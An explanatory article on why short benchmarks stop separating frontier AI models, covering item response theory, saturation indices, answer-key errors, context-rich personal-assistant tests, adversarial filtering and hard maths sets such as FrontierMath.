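# Designing tests that still tell frontier AI models apart: long contexts, real tasks and graded answers

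## What it takes for a test to tell two models apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, although some rules give partial credit and others count how often a judge (a person or another model) prefers one model's answer to another's. Nobody can test a model on everything people might ask of it, so the items serve as a sample. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the value of benchmarks to this role as proxies for real-world performance.

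Frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, are hard to compare. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They correctly answer nearly all short questions that have one right answer, and a test cannot rank two models if both get almost perfect scores. Discrimination is the ability of an item or benchmark to give different scores to models of different ability. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable one.

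Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Everything a model receives with a request (the question, any instructions, attached documents, earlier conversation) is its context, and the context window is the most it can take in at once. An agent is a model that works in steps, calling a tool such as a web browser, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model in a test. It supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and limits, so a score never reflects the model alone. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the computing power used to answer, and test settings often differ from those of real products.

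### Ranking, tracking progress, showing a limit

People use benchmarks for three different purposes. They want to know whether a new model beats the old one, how fast the field is moving over the years, and sometimes whether any model can do a particular job. For that last purpose, the useful result may be that none can. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) traces many current confusions about benchmarks and leaderboards to people treating aims much like these as interchangeable.

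A ranking depends only on the gap between two scores, and the choice of test items can change which model comes out ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the whole index, 166 to 164, but behind on the software benchmarks, 164 to 167. Someone who used the overall figure to choose a model for writing code would have picked the wrong one.

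A single benchmark can rarely track progress for years, because it can only compare models within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper of that name, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%, so only the models in between can be compared. Epoch combined about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty to estimate one capability number for each of around 200 models. This allows a long trend to continue even after the best models reach the top score on an individual benchmark.

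To show a limit, a test needs a standard that the models fail to meet. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own daily work and graded the results against a list of criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria. This result doesn't rank the two models, but it clearly shows that Epoch could not hand over the work, because all of their outputs would have been sent back for revision or thrown out if a human had submitted them. In a November 2026 follow-up called *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models and found that none of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

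OpenAI's GDPval is a set of self-contained professional tasks. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, models matched the human experts shortly after its release, while the economic effects stayed muted. GDPval measured real progress on the kind of tasks it contained, but it was a poor leading indicator of automation.

### The three conditions for separation

To tell two models apart, a test needs items on which they perform differently, scoring that captures the difference, and enough items to distinguish the gap from chance.

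A test can rank two models only through the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because every other item adds the same amount to both scores. Which items those are depends on the pair. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one experienced user's opinion, not a measurement, but if it is right, a test made of a thousand everyday requests would show almost no difference between the two models. Making the items harder doesn't always help, because a test can't separate two models that both fail every item.

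Scoring can hide differences between models' answers. If two reports are both acceptable but only one catches an error in the source data, a pass-or-fail rule gives both a pass. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance jobs, has human graders decide whether a client who accepted the original freelancer's work would likely accept the model's. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, says he thinks this is good enough while failures are obvious, as when a model asked for the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob, but he expects finer judgements to be harder. A coarse rule can be adequate for showing that models are far below a standard and still be of little help in ranking two that have reached it.

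Then there is chance. For a score $s$ on $n$ items, the usual approximation to the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and for the gap between two models one adds the two squared errors before taking the root. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a version of this formula (with a deliberately reduced $n$, so that huge benchmarks do not dominate their comparison) and treat a gap below 1.96 standard errors as no reliable difference. Suppose one model scores 84% and another 80%. On 100 items the gap would have to exceed about 10.6 points, so four points mean very little. On 2,500 items the threshold falls to about 2.1 points, and the same four-point gap is convincing.

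The extra items have to discriminate between the models, though. If someone expands the 100-item test with 2,400 easy questions that both models answer correctly, the four-item lead shrinks to 0.16 points, below the threshold of roughly 0.5, so the longer test still cannot tell them apart.

### The classic recipe and what Epoch would change

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) describes the design that most reasoning benchmarks share. The tasks are short and text only, their output is easy to grade, and human experts can do them, typically within several hours.

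People liked this recipe because text-only items need no special tools, short ones are cheap to run, and a program can mark simple answers the same way for every model. Paying people to grade a thousand answers for each new model would have cost far too much. Experts can write the answer key, check each other's questions, and take the test themselves to provide a score to compare models against. The recipe was even easier to follow when models were weak. Burnham recalls on Epoch AI's podcast that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark on which scores started at zero.

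Language researchers moved from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, to the harder SuperGLUE and then to MMLU, a test of professional knowledge. Frontier models had effectively solved MMLU by early 2026, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, remained difficult for frontier models for about two years.

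Epoch's proposal is to give up at least one element of the recipe and keep the rest.

Dropping the text-only restriction is the easiest change. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked them in which step each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%. Informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. The answers are still easy to mark, and one person can still build a test like this in a week.

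Longer tasks are another option, with mixed results so far. In early long-context tests, the model had to keep track of partly synthetic data that filled its context window. On one of them, GraphWalks, Claude Mythos reached 80% where earlier models had stayed below 40%, so Epoch suspects that this design has little room left to tell models apart. It sees more room in very large software projects and in runs of strategy games where a model would have to improve from one game to the next. But longer tasks are not always harder. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with the evaluation group METR, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, says on Epoch AI's podcast that models had already mastered many of its early tasks before release, including one that he guesses would take an unaided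 engineer several weeks. The models could keep checking their own progress because the target was so exact.

Much real work produces output that is hard to grade. Epoch AI suggests using institutions in which people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews, story contests and scientific conferences. This has worked at least once, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI proofs by the same criteria they applied to the students.

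The remaining option is to aim above human ability. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Optimisation tasks, such as making numerical code run faster, also fit, because a model that passes the human baseline can still score higher. Open problems are better for finding models' limits than for ranking models, because if two models each solve one problem out of a handful, the results don't show which is stronger.

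All of this takes more time and money than the old method did. On the podcast, Burnham advises releasing a few of the harder items early as a trial, and changing the plan if models solve them.

### One request, with and without a person behind it

If a prompt asks "How should I prepare for this interview?" and gives no other context, any strong model will recommend reading about the company, rehearsing a few examples from past work and preparing some questions. Two such answers may differ in length and tone, but a judge has little reason to call either one better.

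Suppose the model also receives a year of the person's messages. They show that a recruiter has moved the interview to Thursday and changed it to a timed case study. In March, the person told a friend about running out of time in a similar exercise. An old colleague works at the company. The person often mentioned a plan to relocate in spring, but quietly dropped it in August. A good answer would put timed practice before Thursday, suggest calling the colleague and leave out the relocation. A weaker one might use the old date, or give the generic list despite finding every fact. A judge can check these differences, which the models had no chance to show when they received only the request.

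Several recent benchmarks rest on this idea. *MyPCBench* (2026) criticizes most tests of computer-using agents for running on empty desktops, where an agent may show that it can order food but never has to find out which restaurant the user orders from every Friday. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) scatters facts about invented people across messages and calendar entries, so that an illness shows up only through things like pharmacy visits. In one example, a user with diabetes asks an agent to buy chocolate. Buying it would be correct if the agent had no records, but an agent that has them must decide whether to warn the user, ask a question or propose something else.

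*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows that context can change the result of a comparison between models, though the models it tested are now old. The researchers attached short question-and-answer pairs about the user's needs to vague requests and gave them to both the answering models and the judges. With model judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama 3.1 405B by 47.4% to 47.1% without this context and by 75.3% to 24.5% with it. The context also reversed the order of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, for both human and model judges. Human judgments shifted less, and human ties between Claude and Llama rose from about 4% to 20%, so part of the swing among model judges probably reflects how strictly they check stated requirements.

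The judge needs the context too. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a judge model rate the safety of identical health and financial advice with and without a profile of the user. When the judge saw the profile, its rating of advice to highly vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. The study did not validate the judge against human raters on a large scale, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

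Real records also add information. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on multiple-choice questions about the preferences of 42 people. Without any records, the models averaged 34.8%, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. With several weeks of each person's activity log, about half of it real entries and half synthetic additions, they averaged 47.2%. When the models also received a profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra led with 73.2% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 50.0%. That gap is wide, but GPT-6.1 Sol's 72.9% was within sampling noise of the top score.

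## Why short single questions stop separating strong models

### How much one question can reveal

Examination boards have long used item response theory to study how individual test questions behave, and AI researchers now apply it to benchmarks. In a common version, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, $P$ is one half. The other parameter, $a$, is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply $P$ rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. Nobody can observe these numbers directly. Researchers record which models got which items right, then look for the values that best explain the record. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this with the results of 102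 language models on six benchmarks.

The curve of $P$ against ability is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On short questions, frontier models are on the flat part at the top. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 and two models differ by half a unit of ability. If the item's difficulty lies midway between their abilities, they succeed about 44% and 56% of the time. If the item is so easy that the weaker model succeeds 98% of the time, the stronger one succeeds 98.8% of the time. The same difference in ability then produces a difference in results of less than one percentage point, rather than twelve.

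An item's information measures how much an answer to it narrows down the model's ability:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

When $P$ is 0.5, $P(1-P)$ is 0.25. When $P$ is 0.98, it is 0.0196, about one thirteenth as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred items that a model gets right half the time give a standard error of 0.2. If the model gets each item right 98% of the time, reaching the same standard error takes almost 1,280 items. The formula is symmetric, so items that a model fails 98% of the time are just as uninformative.

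The formula squares discrimination, $a$. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this a strong effect because doubling $a$ quadruples the information, but that holds only if $P$ stays the same. $P$ changes with $a$ when an item's difficulty is far from the model's ability. For a model two units above an item's difficulty, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 lifts $P$ from 88% to 98%, and the information falls from 0.105 to 0.071. A steep item therefore separates models very well near its difficulty and poorly elsewhere.

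Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, found this problem when they fitted a version of the theory to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. They then ranked the stronger models on various subsets of the items and compared each ranking with one from public sites where people vote on models' answers. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.24 using all the items, 0.38 using a thousand items with the highest discrimination, and 0.90 using a thousand with the highest information. The strong group had at most eight models, so a few swapped pairs would change these figures a lot, and none of the models is close to today's frontier. Still, the result fits the theory, because most of the items were too easy to help rank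 the strong models, and choosing those with the highest discrimination didn't solve that.

Hofmann and colleagues choose items while the test is running. After each answer, they update their estimate of the model's ability and pick the item that gives the most information about a model at that level. On MMLU, this gave less noisy and more valid results than random selection, with one fiftieth of the items. They were testing models partway through training, so a pool of mixed difficulty could supply easy items early on and hard ones later. The method would not work if every item in the pool were too easy for the model.

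Some items don't separate models at all. Before fitting their own version of the curve, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 1,685 of about 21,000 items because every generative model they tested gave the same answer. On most of these items, all the models were right. The models ranged from a very small one to frontier ones, so even a large gap in ability made no difference on these items.

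*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that item parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from human exams, which often have very large samples of test takers. A single ability number is also a simplification because, according to *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), models can differ systematically in which items favour them. Two models with the same estimated ability may therefore get quite different questions wrong.

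### Wrong answer keys and the real ceiling

The curve above climbs towards 100%, but errors in a real benchmark's answer key may put that score out of reach. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. No improvement in ability can raise that score further, even though the last five points look like headroom.

Land and Bikel allow for this by adding a floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$ to the curve:

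$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

The floor accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The ceiling, $d$, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key. It is close to 1 for a sound item, however hard, but can be close to zero when the key is wrong, because better models put more probability on a different answer.

Land and Bikel find such items by fitting each one twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and checking which fit explains the responses better. Of the 200 items this method flagged most strongly, 95% had wrong answer keys. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which reviewed the opinions of several strong models, so it partly measures agreement among models. A low ceiling can also come from a question that is ambiguous or too hard for every model in the panel.

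Nearly two years ago, faulty questions already caused a large share of the remaining "errors" on older benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found problems in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems on which the best models then scored about 95%. They also revised samples from fifteen benchmarks. On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Other failures were real. For instance, most of the models they tested misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" is full of ink.

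This makes a lead near the ceiling hard to interpret. A model can score above the true ceiling only by giving wrong answers that match the key, perhaps because it saw the key in training. Land and Bikel found a possible case among reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. One reward model agreed with the mistaken keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the cause was leaked data or tuning to that benchmark.

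### From one item to a whole benchmark

Few leaderboards publish which model got which item right, so item response theory often can't be used. Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index that needs only the top scores and the number of items.

They take the five best scores on a benchmark, from $s_1$ down to $s_5$, and compute the spread, $s_1 - s_5$. Next they estimate how much of a spread chance alone could produce. They use the standard error of a gap between two scores, but because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, they replace the number of items $n$ with an effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$:

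$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Dividing the spread by this error gives a ratio of signal to noise, and the index turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = \exp(-R^2)$$

An index near 1 means the spread among the top five is tiny compared with the estimated noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, and low from 0.01 to 0.3.

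Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective sample size is 20. The two variance terms are 0.0736 and 0.09, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1636/20}$, or about 0.090. The two-point spread is 0.22 standard errors, and the index is $\exp(-0.049)$, or about 0.95, which counts as very high saturation.

With the full 400 items in the formula, the standard error is 0.020, $R$ is 0.99 and the index is about 0.38. The scores haven't changed, but the benchmark's rating has dropped from very high saturation to moderate. Counting every item multiplies $R^2$ by $\sqrt{n}$, so the choice of item count matters more for larger benchmarks.

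Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks: MATH-500 (competition maths problems), LiveBench (questions that the maintainers refresh regularly), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions). The last column below shows the result of applying their formula to the same figures with every item counted.

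| Benchmark | Items | Spread of top five (points) | Index with $n^{0.5}$ | Index with full $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The column that uses the full sample size accounts for luck in which questions the test contains, but not for other noise, such as prompt wording, so it can make a gap look more certain than it is. The column that uses the square root makes the error larger, but the square root is a convenient compromise, not an estimate of that extra noise. The benchmarks rank in much the same order either way, apart from those that drop to practically zero. The index is useful for roughly comparing many benchmarks, but it's a poor guide to whether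 one particular lead is real.

The labels can also mislead. The researchers count a difference as reliable at 1.96 standard errors, where the index is about 0.02. Across most of the "low saturation" band, the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is therefore too small to be reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, which falls in this band, the gap is 1.23 standard errors.

### What sixty benchmarks show

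To see which benchmarks last, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. These mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, and that appeared in at least five reports. They then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old. For each one, 23 researchers recorded properties such as who wrote the questions, what form the answers take and whether the test data is public.

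Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high, but the exact count depends on the settings. Using the full sample size left only 18% of benchmarks in the same band, and using the top three models instead of the top five left 48%. The ranking of benchmarks was much steadier, with correlations of about 0.9 between settings. It is therefore safer to conclude that saturation is common than that it affects nearly half of the benchmarks. The scores also come from an older frontier, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 near the top, so more of these benchmarks may have saturated since.

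Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% are saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index also rises, from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age is one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that also includes test size, popularity, answer format and other properties. Citation counts have no significant link with saturation once the researchers account for age.

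Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers keep optimising against the same fixed target. That may well happen, but item response theory offers a simpler explanation. An old question stays equally difficult while new models become more able, so it stops telling them apart even if no developer has ever looked at it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't identified the cause.

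The sample may also understate the effect of age, because developers stop reporting results on benchmarks that no longer help them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without MMLU or MATH-500 scores, but adds that developers may leave out scores for other reasons, such as cost or marketing. Either way, a benchmark that everyone has dropped is unlikely to have an up-to-date leaderboard, so the study would exclude it. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, which is shorter than the weak age trend would suggest.

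Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, and they recommend more items as one way to keep a benchmark useful. But their saturation index includes the number of items, so some link between size and saturation would appear even if large and small benchmarks had identical spreads of scores. For example, if the top scores are 92% and 90%, the index is 0.95 with 400 items and 0.78 with 10,000. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since more informative items do reduce noise, but the regression can't show how much of the link comes from the benchmarks rather than the formula. One check would be to repeat the analysis with a measure that doesn't include test size, such as the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses.

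**Private test sets.** We don't yet know whether keeping test questions secret delays saturation. Secrecy seemed to make no difference in the study by Akhtar and colleagues, who state in their conference abstract that hiding test data has no protective effect and list the idea among myths to bust in their slides. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to support that conclusion. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%, which leaves room for a very large benefit or none. Secrecy can keep answers out of training data, but it can't make an easy question hard, so it would be surprising if it prevented saturation altogether.

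**Answer format.** The comparison between closed formats, such as multiple choice, and free-form answers is better balanced, because the two groups have 28 and 31 benchmarks of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between them. However, the free-form group includes benchmarks like MATH-500, where the model writes out its answer but each problem has one correct result. The finding suggests that removing the answer options does little to extend a benchmark's lifespan. It is much weaker evidence about long reports or advice that a judge must grade for quality.

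Scores on realistic tasks can also bunch up before scores on short questions do. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) compared the top five models on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, as of March 2026. Their scores were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench but 9.1 points apart on the short science questions of GPQA Diamond. Part of this contrast comes from choosing the models by their SWE-bench scores, because the top five models on any test tend to score similarly on it. Most of the scores also came from the models' developers.

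Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, and Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that have held up. This is plausible, since experts can write harder questions, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the groups are small once age is taken into account. Some expert-written benchmarks are also saturated by their measure, including the two they use to illustrate their records, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The top five scores on GPQA Diamond range from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives a saturation index of 0.80 with the 564 questions in their table. Zhou and colleagues list only 198 questions, and with that number the index would be 0.88.

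Two other apparent safeguards did no better. Multilingual benchmarks were 16 months younger on average than English-only ones, which may explain why they looked more durable. Benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from those with freely written questions. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular updates, but LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both have a high index even though they add new questions over time. New questions can keep out leaked answers, but they separate strong models again only if they are also hard enough.

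### Saturated, stagnant or solved

Top models can have similar scores without being close to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling, and stagnant when they are indistinguishable but score well below it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against treating a fixed score, such as 90%, as a sign of saturation for every benchmark.

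The index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because the researchers use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling and leave out the distance to 100%. LiveBench has the highest index of the five worked cases, 0.99, but its top scores are about 79%. Some of the 29 "saturated" benchmarks may therefore be stagnant, so the total isn't a reliable count of solved tasks.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to retire a benchmark. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as Akhtar and colleagues say happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If its maintainers had dropped it while all the models were stuck, they would have lost a test that later became informative again. Stagnation can also result from flaws in the test. OpenAI reported that in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, many of the tasks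 models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

A third possibility is that the question does not contain enough information for a reliable answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the saturation index to different types of task. Maths benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks and two sets of more ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, also had high saturation, but their top scores were well below the maximum.

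Majumdar explains this with a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. It equals $I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the target output, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty knowing $X$ removes. A complete arithmetic problem has a ceiling of 1. A request for advice has a lower ceiling if the right answer depends on facts about the person that the model doesn't have. Supplying those facts raises the ceiling, but no amount of context can settle a question that is purely a matter of taste.

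The mathematics shows that such limits can exist, but not that they explain these particular scores. Inconsistent judges, incomplete answer keys or a weakness that all current models share would produce the same cluster below the maximum. Researchers could test whether the limits are the cause by adding the missing context and seeing if the scores rise and spread apart.

Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues stress that top models near the ceiling of a valid benchmark may have mastered the task. A test of basic arithmetic that every frontier model passes has served its purpose, and making it harder would turn it into a test of something else. The original test can still show whether a new model has got worse.

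A high score is weak evidence of mastery unless someone has checked the remaining errors. GSM8K looked finished at 95%, and developers had begun to leave it out of their reports. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions from their fifteen benchmarks, none of the models they tested could get a perfect score on most of them. Those models are now old, and their successors may have fixed the failures, but scores on the uncorrected benchmarks could not show whether they had. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case for policy, because regulators can wrongly conclude that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

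### Information that the score leaves out

A right-or-wrong mark captures only a small part of what a model produces when it answers a question. Two models may reach the correct result, one by a direct argument and the other after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether such differences in reasoning can predict ability once the scores no longer do.

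The researchers simulated saturation with past models and benchmarks in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they selected the items that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. They kept only the new models' correct solutions to those items, so every model had a perfect score. They then used these solutions to try to predict how well each model would do on the harder items.

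The best method was to have a judge model compare solutions in pairs. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its prediction error was less than a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. Predictions based on simple features, such as the length and style of the answers, were not significantly better than those based on the scores. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science.

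So an item can still hold information about ability after models' scores on it have stopped varying. Extracting that information is harder than marking answers, and it doesn't always work. In maths and science, paired comparison failed to beat the saturated scores in four of the ten half-year periods tested. It underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved problems differently from the earlier reference models. The method also works best with full reasoning records, which developers of closed models don't consistently provide.

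## What harder, repeated and reworded short questions can still show

Short questions are convenient, so benchmark makers have good reason to try improving them before giving them up. Some write harder questions. Others ask easy ones many times in slightly different forms, or count how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

### Questions that current models fail

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers tried each question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This adversarial filtering makes the first scores low almost by definition.

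Filtering lowers the scores of the models used as the filter more than those of other models. Suppose models A and B are equally able, and each answers 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. Both fail the same 100 questions, A alone fails another 100, and B alone fails a different 100. If the organisers filter with A, they keep the 200 questions that A failed, so A starts at 0% while B scores 50%. On a second run A would score slightly above 0%, since some of its failures were bad luck. Filtering with several models doesn't remove the problem, because every model outside the group still benefits, including all later ones. So the first jump in scores after a filtered benchmark comes out overstates how much models have improved.

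Filters that remove questions a model answers correctly also let faulty questions through. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and the model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps the 19 sound questions the model missed and nearly all of the 5 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to find them some other way.

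Humanity's Last Exam still separates some frontier models. At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 57.2% with tools, while three Claude models scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. With 2,500 questions, a gap of about 2.7 points is enough to rule out chance. But the top score has barely moved since April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached 64.7%, according to AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The remaining questions may be very hard, or many of their answer keys may be wrong, and the total scores can't show which.

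Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose much faster. Professional mathematicians wrote its 50 research-level problems, some of which can take experts weeks to solve. The set was finished in June 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 13%, in an early test. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

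Part of that rise came from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The revised set has 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers and Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% to 36. That 9.8-point gap is smaller than the roughly 11 points the usual formula requires.

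OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which could have given its models an advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one, solving 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch held back. The difference was not statistically significant.

Problems that nobody has solved are harder still. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, all open as of August 2026. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The set is currently too hard to rank these models, but it leaves plenty of room to measure later ones.

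Even open problems can run out. Once a solution is public, a later model may simply repeat it, so the problem is no longer a fair test. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them, with 63% of those fully solved.

### Are expert question-writers running out?

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that useful questions are getting scarce because they must be too hard for current models to solve reliably, have well-defined answers, and be writable with reasonable human effort. Making a problem longer or more complicated often adds ambiguity faster than real difficulty.

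Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this into an economic argument in which expert judgement is the scarce input. They give each question a discriminating power, which in the notation of the previous section is

$$d_j = \phi(b_j-\theta)(1-z_j)$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of frontier models. Like item information, $\phi$ peaks when difficulty and ability are equal, so only harder questions remain useful as models improve. The term $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have optimised for it. Esposito and Zhang then assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, and conclude that maintaining a benchmark becomes ever more expensive.

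The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion about cost depends entirely on the assumption. To support that assumption, Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, where Esposito is chief economist. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. The premium people earned over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

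This shows that difficult evaluation work pays better. It doesn't show that costs rise as models improve, which would require data over time. It also doesn't show that the better-paid people write questions that separate models, since the analysis includes no model results. Esposito and Zhang list the relationship between evaluators' credentials and question difficulty as an open question. Most benchmark projects could afford a premium of that size, although hard questions also take more hours to write.

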